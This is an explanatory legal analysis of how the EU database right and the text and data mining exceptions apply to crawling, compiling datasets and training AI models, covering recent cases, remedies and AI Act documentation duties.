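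A developer that meets every condition of the text and data mining exceptions may still face a claim under Article 7(5) of the Database Directive, which covers repeated small takings. Both exceptions refer to Article 7(1), the right against taking a substantial part, but not to Article 7(5).

### Who can use each exception

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
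| Purpose | Mining for scientific research | Any mining, including commercial |
| Can the rightholder opt out? | No | Yes, by expressly reserving its rights |
| Can a contract rule it out? | No | Probably |
| How long the user may keep copies | For scientific research, including checking results | As long as the mining requires |

The row on contracts follows from Article 7(1) of the 2019 Directive, which makes contract terms unenforceable if they contradict Article 3 but doesn't mention Article 4.

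A research organisation is a university, institute or other body whose primary goal is research, or education that includes research. It must be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research or have a public-interest mission. A company with decisive influence over it must not get preferential access to its results. An institute would not qualify if a chip maker controlled it and received its corpora six months before anyone else. Under the preamble, research organisations may still work with companies and use their technology for the mining.

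Article 3 excuses only copies made by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions. If a university compiles a corpus from a job site that has reserved its rights, the university can ignore the reservation. A company that later downloads the corpus makes its own copy of the advertisements, so it must rely on Article 4, under which the reservation applies.

A non-profit that only collects and stores web pages might not qualify for Article 3, since its primary goal has to be research or education. It could argue that it is an archive, which counts as a cultural heritage institution. But it would still have to show that it copies pages to mine them for research.

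Neither exception covers publication, because both permit "reproductions and extractions" but not re-utilisation. The teaching exception in Article 5 of the same Directive is broader and permits "digital use". Even if Article 4 excused the crawl, a compiler that posts a dataset of job advertisements for download needs some other justification for posting it, as does a chatbot provider that shows users the listings.

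Researchers face the same limit. *Key Issues* (2026), which Creative Commons submitted to the European Commission, proposed clarifying Article 3 so that researchers could publicly share the datasets they mine, which would let others reproduce their work. The proposal suggests that the exception does not clearly allow such sharing now.

### Lawful access and keeping the copies

Both exceptions require lawful access. According to the preamble, this includes access to content that is freely available online and to content reached through a subscription. A crawler that fetches public job advertisements should therefore have lawful access, while one that bypasses a paywall should not.

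Some pages fall between these cases because anyone can view them but the site restricts downloading. Suno, a company whose AI generates songs, had circumvented YouTube's download restrictions to scrape music, and the Munich Regional Court found that it lacked lawful access, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), a report from a journalists' union branch. A crawl operator might lose the exception in the same way if it spread its requests over thousands of internet addresses to avoid a job site's limit of 50 page views an hour.

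Article 3(3) lets rightholders restrict even researchers to protect the security and integrity of their networks and databases, for example by checking users' internet addresses or requiring a login. The measures must not go beyond what security requires. A job site can slow down a university's crawler that is overloading its server, but it can't use security to justify blocking all researchers permanently.

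Article 4(2) allows a developer to keep copies for as long as necessary for the mining. That should cover a corpus the developer still uses to train or test models. An archive of old snapshots that nobody plans to use is harder to justify, even though it may do the database maker little harm.

Under Article 3, a research organisation can keep its copies to verify results, provided it stores them securely. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* points out that empirical research generally depends on the data remaining available for checking.

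The trained model may itself contain copies. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) held in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) that a language model that has memorised literary works contains unlawful reproductions of them. It was willing to infer memorisation by comparing the original with the model's answer to a simple prompt. The ruling concerned copyright, but if a model recited thousands of a glossary's definitions, the glossary's maker could similarly argue that the model still holds the contents of the database and that the developer no longer needs them there for analysis.

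### What counts as a rights reservation

Article 4 doesn't apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the use of its material "in an appropriate manner". Under the preamble, a reservation for content on the open web is appropriate only if made by machine-readable means.

German courts have considered what this requires in *Kneschke v LAION*, a copyright case. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit association that publishes datasets for AI research. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), a translated press release from Germany's Federal Court of Justice, sets out the facts and the earlier rulings.

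In the second half of 2021, LAION took a US dataset of image addresses and descriptions, downloaded the images and used software to check whether each description matched its image. It then published the addresses and descriptions of 5.85 billion matching pairs, without the images. One of the downloaded images was a preview of a photograph by Kneschke from the website of a stock photo agency, which prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

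The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024, and the Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal in December 2025. The appeal court held that the preview was lawfully accessible and that checking an image against its description was text and data mining. It didn't matter whether later training of AI models would also count as mining.

The agency's reservation failed because it was in natural language and Kneschke hadn't shown that software could read such a reservation at the time of the download. That reasoning is specific to 2021, when the download took place. A crawl operator in 2026 can have a language model read a site's terms of use, and the preamble of the 2019 Directive lists a website's terms and conditions among the machine-readable means. The regional court had also suggested, without deciding the point, that natural language might be enough.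 A site owner whose terms prohibit mining in plain English therefore has a better argument against a recent crawl than Kneschke had against LAION.

The appeal court also held that the research exception applied. It classed LAION as a research organisation and creating the dataset as applied research, even though commercial developers can use it. On this view, the reservation would not have helped Kneschke even if it had been machine-readable.

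The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, a news agency report. Kneschke's lawyer argued that mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION compared one image with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining, because it produced the information that the image and text matched.

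Unternehmen-Heute also reports that Koch explained that the court must refer any open questions about the EU rules to the European Court of Justice. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (late November 2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the German court's decision. If the court refers questions that day, a final ruling could take much longer.

How the German courts rule on the form of a reservation should matter for databases too, because Article 4(3) sets the same condition for copyright and the database right. The case is less useful for judging how much someone may copy, because LAION needed an exception for a single photograph, while a crawler that copies one record from a large database normally does not infringe the database right and so needs no exception.

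Even a valid reservation may cover only some of the rights in a page. A job site can reserve its database right, but an employer may hold the copyright in the text of an advertisement. If only the employer has reserved its rights, Article 4 may still excuse the extraction from the database, but the copyright in the advertisement has to be assessed separately.

Creative Commons complains that there is no agreed standard for reservations and that crawlers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt, a file listing the pages a site does not want crawlers to fetch. It proposes a standard and an EU register of opt-outs. Until they exist, a cautious developer should respect any reservation made in robots.txt, the page's metadata or the site's terms. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting reservations.

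### When a reservation arrives halfway through

A site can reserve its rights after a crawler has visited it several times. Suppose a job site has 200,000 listings, and a commercial crawler copies 4,000 of them at random for each monthly snapshot. The site reserves its rights after the sixth snapshot, but the crawler continues for another six months. The twelve snapshots together contain about 22% of the listings, and the last six contain about 11%.

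If Article 4 excused the earlier takings, the developer would argue that only the later 11% counts under Article 7(5). The European Court of Justice applies Article 7(5) to unauthorised acts, and it is hard to call copies unauthorised when an exception permits them. The maker could reply that a court should assess all the takings together, since the developer now holds 22% of the listings. The developer's argument seems better, because otherwise copying that was lawful at the time would later become part of an infringement.

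A late reservation can still affect old snapshots if somebody copies them again. A company that downloads the first six snapshots a year later carries out its own extraction, after the site has reserved its rights. Article 4(3) makes no special provision for copying from an archive, so it is safer to check for reservations on both the crawl date and the download date, although the company might argue that only the crawl date matters.

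### The missing reference to Article 7(5)

Articles 3 and 4 each list the rights to which their exception applies. The only Database Directive rights on either list are those in "Article 5(a) and Article 7(1)". Article 5(a) concerns copying a database that is original enough for copyright. Neither list includes Article 7(5).

The main argument for extending the exceptions to Article 7(5) is that permission to take everything should include permission to take it in pieces. The European Court of Justice reads Article 7(5) as only preventing people from circumventing Article 7(1). If Article 4 permits a developer to copy a whole database at once, copying it gradually doesn't circumvent Article 7(1).

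The opposite, strict reading has odd results. If a job site with 100,000 advertisements hasn't reserved its rights, Article 4 excuses a developer that copies them all in a day. But on the strict reading, a developer that copies 3,000 different advertisements a month can be liable, even though after thirty months it has copied only 90% of them and has put less load on the site's server.

Some of the wording also supports the developer. The preamble describes the research exception as an exception to "the right to prevent extraction from a database", without limiting that right to substantial parts. The Database Directive also tends to use paragraph 1 to refer to the right as a whole. Article 7(3), for instance, allows a maker to transfer "the right referred to in paragraph 1", and few people would conclude that a maker who has transferred that right can still sue over repeated small takings.

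A database maker would answer that courts interpret exceptions to exclusive rights strictly, and that the EU chose its references carefully. Article 4 cites particular points of the database and software rules rather than whole articles, so the EU could easily have added Article 7(5). Article 1(2) of the 2019 Directive also leaves existing database rules intact, apart from certain amendments.

Careful drafting doesn't prove that the omission was deliberate. The drafters may have left Article 7(5) out of a list of rights because it is worded as a prohibition. The same Directive's exceptions for teaching and for preserving cultural heritage also name only Article 7(1). If each omission were deliberate, a library could copy an entire database from its collection to preserve it, but might infringe by copying it a little at a time.

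The gap also predates the 2019 Directive. Article 9 of the Database Directive allowed member states to permit the extraction of "a substantial part" for teaching or scientific research, and its text also omits repeated small parts. The argument from Article 1(2) has a different weakness. Read literally, that provision would also protect Article 7(1) from the exceptions, which can't be right because both exceptions refer explicitly to Article 7(1).

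One practical reason to treat repeated crawling more harshly is that it can keep a copy up to date. A single copy of a job site soon becomes useless to job seekers, while monthly crawls could support a rival service. But a strict reading doesn't address this problem well. It would catch a developer that takes a few new advertisements each month, yet allow one that copies the entire site every month, because each full copy is a substantial part and falls under Article 7(1), to which the exceptions apply.

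The argument that the exceptions cover repeated small takings is therefore stronger, mainly because it fits the purpose that the European Court of Justice gave to Article 7(5). But the Court hasn't ruled on the question, and a national court that puts more weight on the wording could decide against the developer. The risk may be lower in member states that treat repeated small takings as taking a substantial part, since an exception for substantial parts then seems to cover them.

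The table shows what a reservation changes on each reading. It applies where the crawler had lawful access and the copying would otherwise infringe Article 7(5).

| Who copies, and why | Has the site reserved its rights? | If the exceptions cover repeated small takings | If they cover only substantial parts taken at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company, to train a model | No | Article 4 excuses the copying | The copying infringes |
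| A company, to train a model | Yes | The copying infringes | The copying infringes |
| A university, for research | Yes or no | Article 3 excuses the copying | The copying infringes |

For the small takings, a reservation therefore affects the company's case only on the more generous reading, because on the strict reading Article 4 never excused them. Even on the strict reading, a reservation would matter if the company had copied a substantial part in one run. On either reading, a reservation doesn't create an infringement by itself, and the maker still has to prove its investment, the extent of the copying and the harm.

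### What Advocate General Szpunar said about AI training

*Like Company v Google* is the first case about generative AI to reach the European Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, complains that Google used its news articles to train the language models behind the Gemini chatbot and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. The Hungarian court asked two questions about training and two about the answers.

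Advocate General Szpunar, who also wrote the opinion in CV-Online, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's Spanish-language press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the Court not to answer the questions about training. He considered them hypothetical because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles, and because the press publishers' right at issue covers only the online use of publications, which in his view does not include training.

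Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, nevertheless gave his view, for completeness, that the text and data mining exception generally permits developers to use protected material to train language models. This helps developers because Article 4 can excuse training only if training counts as mining. But he also warned that his views on the hypothetical matters would sometimes be only provisional and that he might refine them in future cases.

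Szpunar also considered the three-step test, which the 2019 Directive applies to both mining exceptions. Under this test, an exception can apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the material and must not unreasonably prejudice the rightholder's legitimate interests. He concluded that training meets all three requirements, so the test gives no reason to read the exception more narrowly.

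The last two requirements are almost identical to the conditions for harm in Article 7(5). A database maker could therefore argue that any crawl which infringes Article 7(5) also fails the three-step test, so no exception could excuse it. A developer could argue that if training neither conflicts with normal exploitation nor causes unreasonable prejudice, a crawl for training may not infringe Article 7(5) in the first place, and the missing reference wouldn't matter.

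Neither argument is conclusive, because the same words can mean different things in different laws. Article 7(5) concerns harm to the investment in a particular database, whereas Szpunar was assessing training in general. Even if he is right, the maker of a glossary might still show that a developer copied all the entries over a year and that the maker's customers then left.

The post *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don’t allow all unlicensed AI* (2025), on the intellectual property blog IPKat, argues that the text and data mining exceptions do not permit all unlicensed AI development. It also stresses that the steps of the three-step test are cumulative and must be taken in order, so an exception that fails the first step fails the test.

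*Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* focuses on what the finished system does. It argues that AI outputs can affect the normal exploitation of works if people use them as substitutes for the originals, and that this is relevant to the three-step test. The purpose of the crawl therefore matters to a database maker. A chatbot that replaces visits to a dictionary would weaken the developer's case under Article 4, while a model that only learns grammar from the same entries would not.

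Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises the economics behind the opinion. By his count, the opinion rests on 34 premises about markets, 18 of them without a source. The central premise is that publishers can bargain, which he says no competition authority has found. Database makers who reserve their rights may also lack bargaining power. The maker of a small dictionary can opt out of mining, but won't earn a licence fee by doing so if AI companies simply leave the dictionary out of their corpora.

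The opinion says little directly about the database right. The dispute concerns press articles, none of the headings in the analysis refers to databases, and Szpunar omits the reference to the Database Directive when he quotes Article 4. His general conclusion about training should extend to the right in Article 7(1), because Article 4 names that right alongside copyright. But his conclusion doesn't settle whether the exception extends to Article 7(5).

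His advice on chatbot answers also transfers only in part. He proposed that an answer can infringe the press publishers' right if it recognisably reuses the way an article is written, so that the user no longer needs the original, but not if it only reports the facts. A chatbot provider couldn't rely on that distinction under the database right, because a chatbot that restates a job's title, salary and location still passes on contents of the database, even if it reuses none of the advertisement's wording.

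Szpunar's opinion doesn't bind the Court, and the case was still pending in mid-November 2026, as Schrepel notes. The judgment may not deal with training. Szpunar himself advised the Court to leave it aside, and the European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, has also urged caution. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, call the Hungarian reference "factually murky". For a developer, the opinion is therefore a good argument for relying on Article 4, but it isn't yet the law.

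### Taking small parts without an exception

A crawl that takes only a little of each database usually needs no exception from the database right, because Article 8(1) of the Database Directive lets lawful users take insubstantial parts. If a crawler copies 50 advertisements from a site with 100,000 and never returns, a reservation under Article 4 of the DSM Directive makes no difference to the database right, because the crawler's operator isn't relying on that exception. The operator may still need it for the copyright in the 50 texts.

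Article 8(2) limits this freedom by barring a lawful user from acts that conflict with the normal exploitation of the database or unreasonably prejudice the maker's legitimate interests. Unlike Article 7(5), it doesn't require repeated and systematic taking. A maker might therefore try to use it against a single small extraction, such as copying the one new record that customers pay to see. That would be hard to reconcile with Article 8(1), which protects such small takings. The two paragraphs fit together better if the limit applies mainly to conduct that goes beyond taking an insubstantial part, such as overloading the site's server.

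The Directive doesn't define a lawful user. Anyone who visits a site that is open to the public seems to qualify, and the horse-racing ruling's comments on consulting public databases support this. Terms that allow only human visitors probably shouldn't be enough to stop a crawler from being a lawful user. Otherwise, a site could avoid Article 8 by defining lawful use narrowly, and Article 15's limit on contract terms would have very little effect.

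A site has more control over which part of the database people may use. If a user is authorised to use only part of a database, the freedom to take insubstantial parts under Article 8(1) covers only that part. A job site could open its current vacancies to everyone and keep its archive for subscribers. A crawler that got into the archive without a subscription couldn't rely on Article 8(1) there, even if it copied only ten advertisements.

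Whether a job site can enforce a ban on automated copying in its terms of use depends on how much the crawler takes. Article 15 makes the ban void where it would stop a lawful user from taking insubstantial parts. The ban can still apply to someone who copies half the site. It can probably also apply to repeated takings that break Article 7(5), since Article 8 was not meant to protect those.

### Website terms for databases that the Directive does not protect

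The owner of an unprotected database can sometimes restrict scraping more than the maker of a protected one. The European Court of Justice reached this result in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015). PR Aviation ran a fare-comparison website for low-cost airlines, took flight data from Ryanair's site and charged a commission on bookings. Visitors to Ryanair's site had to tick a box accepting its terms, which prohibited automated extraction of data for commercial purposes without a licence.

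The Dutch courts had found that neither copyright nor the database right protected Ryanair's flight data. PR Aviation argued that it could still use the data as a lawful user, and that Article 15 made the contractual ban void. The European Court of Justice disagreed. Articles 8 and 15 apply only to databases that the Directive protects, so they don't limit what the owner of an unprotected database can put in a contract. The contract's validity then depends on national law.

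Under the ruling, an owner that can't show a substantial investment has more freedom to write restrictive terms than one that can. The Court reasoned that the Directive gives makers a strong right against everyone and limits their contracts in return. An owner without that right has only its contracts, so the Directive doesn't limit them.

A crawl that doesn't infringe the database right may therefore still breach a site's terms of use. For example, a football league has no database right in its own fixture list, but its terms could forbid scraping even a single match. A job site with a valid database right couldn't enforce an equally broad ban against a lawful user.

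But a contract binds only those who agree to it. PR Aviation had ticked the box on Ryanair's site, whereas a crawler normally fetches pages without accepting anything. If the terms are only linked at the bottom of the page, the league may struggle to prove that the crawl's operator agreed to them. A compiler that downloads the fixtures from a crawl snapshot has even less connection with the league's site and is probably not bound by its terms.

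It is less clear whether terms can stop a university from mining an unprotected database. The 2019 Directive makes terms that contradict Article 3 unenforceable, but Article 3 is an exception to specific rights. If nobody has any of those rights in the fixture list, the league can argue, as Ryanair did, that the Directive doesn't apply and the league's terms remain valid. The university would reply that it makes no sense to let researchers mine a protected database but not an unprotected one. The university's case is simpler for a news site, where the articles have their own copyright, so Article 3 applies to copying them.

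## Working out where the copying happened and who answers for it

The database right forbids the acts of extraction and re-utilisation, so a corpus doesn't infringe simply by existing. Suppose a university in Graz lawfully compiles a corpus for research from a job site that has reserved its rights, and companies in Vienna and Chicago each copy it to build a product. All three then hold identical files, but the Vienna company may infringe while the Chicago company probably doesn't, because the United States has no database right. To judge whether a corpus is lawful, an auditor needs to know who copied it, when and in which country.

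### What each actor does

| Act | Usual actor | Type of act | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching pages and storing them | Crawl operator | Extraction | Records fetched in all runs |
| Offering the archive for download | Crawl operator | Re-utilisation | Records in the published snapshots |
| Downloading snapshots to filter them | Dataset compiler | Extraction | Records in those snapshots, including any it later deletes |
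| Publishing the finished dataset | Dataset compiler | Re-utilisation | Records left after filtering |
| Downloading the dataset | Model developer | Extraction | Records in the dataset |
| Showing listings to a chatbot's users | Chatbot provider | Re-utilisation | Records that users can reach |

Training involves more copying. In the Apis case, the European Court of Justice held that storing a database's contents in another medium, even temporarily, is extraction. Loading the corpus into a training machine's memory therefore probably counts as extraction. This loading doesn't increase coverage of the database, since the developer already has the same records.

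A company that does the crawling, compiling and training itself is responsible for all of these acts. Where different organisations do the work, DLA Piper's *Can AI training result in copyright infringement?* (2026) predicts that liability for training will most often fall on whoever trained the model, and that people who only type prompts are unlikely to be liable for it. These predictions concern copyright, but they should also hold for the database right, because prompting a model doesn't copy the training corpus.

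### Copying from someone else's copy

In *The British Horseracing Board Ltd and Others v William Hill Organization Ltd*, William Hill had taken its racing data from a licensed user of the database, not from the board. Taking the data indirectly could still count as extraction.

A developer that downloads a public crawl archive is in a similar position. If it downloads all 96 snapshots from the earlier example, it extracts 86% of the job site's listings without sending the site a request.

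A site's permission for a crawl operator to copy its database doesn't automatically extend to a developer who downloads the operator's archive. The developer's best argument would be that the site knew the operator gives its archive to anyone who wants it, and so agreed to later downloads. How far a court would accept that depends on national law and on what the site permitted. A robots.txt file that doesn't mention the crawler is poor evidence that the site consented to the crawl or to later downloads.

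### Whether one download counts as repeated copying

A corpus merged from 96 snapshots results from repeated and systematic copying, but a developer might download it only once. Article 7(5) concerns what the developer does, and a single download isn't repeated. The more natural approach is to apply Article 7(1) and ask whether the corpus contains a substantial part of the database.

The database maker would gain little by arguing that, because a large corpus arrives as thousands of separate files, the developer has repeatedly copied small parts. If the files together contain a substantial part of the database, Article 7(1) should already apply. If they don't, Article 7(5) doesn't help either, because copying them can't reconstruct a substantial part.

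The choice of paragraph still matters if a court reads the text and data mining exceptions strictly. Article 4 could then excuse a developer that took half a job site in one download, but not a crawl operator that had collected the same listings month by month. The choice also affects timing, because in Germany a maker can act against a series of takings before they add up to a substantial part, whereas a claim over a finished download depends on whether it contains one.

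A developer may also combine several corpora. Suppose it downloads four, each with an independent random sample of 8.6% of the job site's listings. Together they contain about 30% of the listings. The figure would be lower for corpora made from the same crawls with similar filters, because they would overlap more. Four downloads for one model could count as repeated and systematic. The maker could also argue that the developer took the whole 30% at once when it copied the merged corpus to its training machines.

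That second argument fits the Court's definition of extraction, but a court might hesitate to accept it. Under it, anyone who backed up a year's worth of small takings would have committed one large taking, so Article 7(5) would rarely be needed.

### When one actor answers for another's copying

Under the rule on indirect extraction, a developer is responsible for everything it copies itself, wherever it got the material, but not for what only others copied, such as listings that a compiler filtered out before publishing its corpus.

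The German court in the car-market case refused to add up what buyers had extracted when they weren't knowingly acting together, which suggests that a court could do so where the parties did cooperate. A developer that pays a contractor to crawl a job site, and chooses the pages, can hardly avoid responsibility for what the contractor extracts. The same should apply to four subsidiaries that each crawl a quarter of the site under a common plan. A developer that donates money to a non-profit crawler and later uses its archive is a harder case. A general donation seems too little to count as cooperation, but a donation in return for deeper crawls of named sites looks much more like a joint project.

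Under English law, a publisher can be liable for its users' copying. In 2013, the Court of Appeal held the bookmaker Stan James jointly liable with its British customers, whose computers copied live football data when they opened part of its website. Stan James had set up the site so that this would happen. A compiler that publishes a corpus likewise intends people to download it, so on this reasoning it might answer for their extraction as well as for its own re-utilisation. But each Stan James customer copied a substantial part, so the ruling doesn't support adding up many insubstantial downloads.

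### Publishing a database to users in another country

The football data had already led to the main European ruling on territory, *Football Dataco v Sportradar* (2012). Football Dataco's database recorded goals, cards and substitutions during matches. Sportradar, a German company, supplied its own live data to bookmakers from servers in Germany and Austria, and Football Dataco accused it of copying. Sportradar argued that the English courts had no jurisdiction because it sent the data only from where its servers were.

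The European Court of Justice rejected this. It held that re-utilisation takes place at least in the recipient's country if there is evidence of what IPPT's digest calls "an intention on the part of the person performing the act to target" the public there. The Court was concerned that companies could otherwise escape the right by moving their servers outside the EU.

A website does not target a country merely because people there can open it. The Court pointed to several possible signs of targeting. Sportradar had data on English matches and contracts with bookmakers that served British customers. The national court could also consider whether Sportradar's fees reflected those bookmakers' British business, and whether the data were available in the customers' language.

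A compiler in California that publishes a collection of Austrian job advertisements, with instructions in German and prices in euros, probably re-utilises them in Austria. A free corpus in 100 languages is a harder case. Its publisher wants everyone to use it, including Austrians, but that may not amount to targeting Austria. Large EU customers or a special German edition would strengthen the database maker's claim.

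The copyright in the same advertisements may follow a different rule. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* notes that the Court has used targeting for the database right and EU trade marks, but looked to the place of the initial upload in a dispute over EU design rights. Advocate General Szpunar suggested in *Grand Production* that a country's copyright law might apply without targeting. The Court did not rule on the point in that case because the national court withdrew its questions.

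### Copying on servers outside the EU

Extraction is harder to bring under the EU right than re-utilisation when it happens abroad. If a crawler in Virginia saves pages from a job site in Vienna, the first stored copy is in Virginia. The Court's definition in the Apis case ties extraction to storage in another medium, which suggests that the extraction takes place in Virginia. The English ruling on Stan James supports this reading, since it treated British customers as extracting data in Britain from servers elsewhere.

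The maker could argue that the transfer starts at its own server in Vienna, that the crawler aimed its requests at Austria, and that the Court didn't let Sportradar escape through its choice of server location. This argument seems the weaker one, because targeting concerns an audience that receives the data, and a crawler that stores pages has no audience yet. It might still succeed, since the Court hasn't decided where such an extraction takes place.

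Downloading from a foreign archive may still be an extraction in the EU. If a compiler in Munich downloads the archive from Virginia, it stores the listings in Germany, and German law applies to its copy. A developer that downloads and trains in Virginia is safer, at least until it publishes the listings or shows them to European users through a chatbot.

A developer's location alone doesn't prove where it did the copying. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, an English copyright case, some of Stability's staff and contractors were based in the United Kingdom. According to DLA Piper, witnesses said that all the work took place on cloud servers elsewhere and that nobody had downloaded the training datasets to British machines. Getty could not prove otherwise and, during the trial, dropped its claim about training. The UK has had a database right separate from the EU's since 2021, and Getty's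 claim under it ended along with its claims about training and outputs.

A maker also has to find a court that can hear the case. It can normally sue an EU company where that company is based. If it sues in a country where the damage occurred, the European Court of Justice's copyright rulings suggest that it can recover only for the damage there. DLA Piper notes that many member states have further rules on jurisdiction, some of which depend on a party's nationality. A court that has jurisdiction won't necessarily apply EU law. Under the EU's Rome II Regulation, it applies the law of the country for which the maker claims protection, and a claim under Austrian law fails if nobody committed a prohibited act in Austria.

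### What the Advocate General and the AI Act add

Szpunar asked about where training took place at the hearing in *Like Company v Google*. Guadamuz (2026), in *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright?*, found this line of questioning "particularly problematic".

In his opinion, Szpunar discussed whether EU law can protect rightholders against training outside the EU, but only as part of the questions he considered hypothetical. He separately concluded that the press publishers' right can apply to a chatbot's answers without breaching the principle of territoriality, under which each country's law governs acts on its own territory. If the Court follows his advice and rules only on the answers, the question of foreign training will remain open.

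The EU has also tried to reach training done abroad through the AI Act, which requires any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. According to the preamble, this requirement applies wherever the training took place, so that no provider gains an advantage by training under weaker copyright rules.

Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, points out a tension between copyright law, which regulates acts where they occur, and the AI Act, which regulates any model available to users in the EU and attempts to cover training elsewhere. Preiss (2025), in a news report on the paper titled *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality*, described the risk of a "legally fraught and unenforceable gap" between the two sets of rules. For example, a developer could follow every law that applied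 to its training in Virginia and still breach the AI Act when it launches the model in Paris.

The main limitation for a database maker is that such a breach doesn't give it a claim for infringement. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026) explains that the AI Act creates no new intellectual property rights and no special infringement action, and that the authorities enforcing it don't decide whether anyone has infringed such rights. The maker might complain to the European Commission's AI Office about a developer that ignores its rights reservation, but to get damages it still has to show that somebody extracted or re-utilised its database in a place where the right applies.

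### What a court can order

Directive 2004/48/EC sets out the remedies for infringing intellectual property rights in the EU, and the European Commission has confirmed that it covers the database right. An injunction orders the infringer to stop. Damages compensate the database maker if the infringer knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that it was infringing. A court can also order infringing goods to be removed or destroyed, but the order must be proportionate and take account of other people's interests.

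| Remedy | Crawl archive | Corpus | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction | Stop crawling the site and offering its pages | Stop copying or distributing the version with the listings | Stop giving users the listings |
| Damages | Loss from the crawling or from later access to the archive | Lost sales to people who use the corpus instead | Loss the maker can trace to the copying |
| Removal or destruction | Delete the site's pages from the snapshots | Delete the listings or release a new version | Retrain or delete the model, if it still contains the listings |

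Deleting a site from a crawl archive is possible but laborious. Archives usually pack pages from many sites into the same large files, so the operator would have to find the site's pages in the index and then rewrite the files that contain them. Removing only the index entries would make the pages harder to find, but anyone who downloaded the complete files would still get them.

Deletion also doesn't remove copies that other people have made. An order against a compiler doesn't bind developers who have already downloaded its corpus, so the maker may have to sue each of them. The 2004 Directive lets courts order infringers to disclose where infringing material came from and who received it. But if the corpus could be downloaded without an account, the compiler may not know who downloaded it.

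If the compiler is anonymous or abroad, the maker can seek an injunction against an intermediary whose services the infringer uses, such as the platform hosting the corpus. The platform may then have to block the dataset even though it did none of the copying at issue. A court that found an infringement only in Austria might limit the order to Austrian users.

An unpaid licence fee is more useful to the maker for setting damages than as evidence of harm. Once the maker has proved infringement by other means, a court can set damages at no less than the fee the developer would have paid for a licence. If comparable licences cost €50,000, the court can award at least that amount without the maker having to calculate exactly how many customers it lost.

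A court's power to order a developer to delete a trained model depends first on whether the model still contains the listings. The Munich court found copies in a model that had memorised song lyrics. The English court in Getty's case found that Stability's model didn't store or reproduce any copyright works, so it wasn't an infringing copy. DLA Piper reported in April 2026 that this point was under appeal. The two rulings concern different models and different laws. For the database right, the maker would also need to show that the model holds a substantial part of the database, and a few advertisements reproduced in its output wouldn't be enough.

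The 2004 Directive extends destruction to materials and tools used mainly to make infringing goods. A database maker might argue that this rule covers a model, but a general chatbot is hardly used mainly to reproduce one job site. Destruction must also be proportionate. If the site lost €20,000 in sales and retraining would cost €5 million, a court would more likely award damages and order the developer to block the listings in the chatbot's answers. The case for deletion is much stronger for a small model built to reproduce a specialist glossary, since most of its value may come from the copied entries.

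## Keeping provenance records that can answer a database claim

A database maker has to prove how much of its database a developer copied, but the developer holds most of the evidence. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their training data. None of those documents measures how much a developer took from a particular site, so developers need to keep more detailed provenance records to answer claims under Article 7(5).

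### What the AI Act requires

Article 53(1) of the AI Act requires a provider of a general-purpose model to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, publish a summary of its training content and keep technical documentation for the authorities. A crawl operator or dataset compiler that never releases a model has none of these duties.

The copyright policy matters to database makers even though the Act refers only to "copyright and related rights". The policy must cover rights reservations under Article 4(3) of the 2019 Directive, and a site can use that provision to reserve its database right.

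The technical documentation comes closest to a provenance record. Prighter's *Annex XI* reproduces the required contents, including the type and provenance of the data, how the provider obtained, selected and filtered them, and the number of data points. But the Annex doesn't require figures for each site. Providers only have to give the documentation to the authorities, on request and in confidence, so a database maker can't demand it. Providers of open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses a systemic risk, but they still need the policy and the summary.

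These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that put its model on the EU market before August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary. Fines for not publishing one can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

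The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. However, it kept the August 2026 date despite industry requests for more time, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, marks no changes to the article. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and has opened a complaint tool, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

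Providers can use the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that their copyright policy is adequate. Signatories to its copyright chapter promise to follow robots.txt and other recognised machine-readable reservations, not to bypass paywalls, and to name a contact for complaints. A job site can use that contact to ask about its listings. But the chapter doesn't require signatories to log which reservation the crawler found on which day.

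### The template for the public summary

Providers must write the summary using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). For pages they crawled or had crawled for them, providers must give the crawler's name, the months in which collection began and ended, and a description of the kinds of site. They must also list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content scraped. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

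A large provider whose crawler reached as many domains as Common Crawl did in November 2026 would have to list about 3.4 million of them, while a start-up with an identical crawl would list 1,000.

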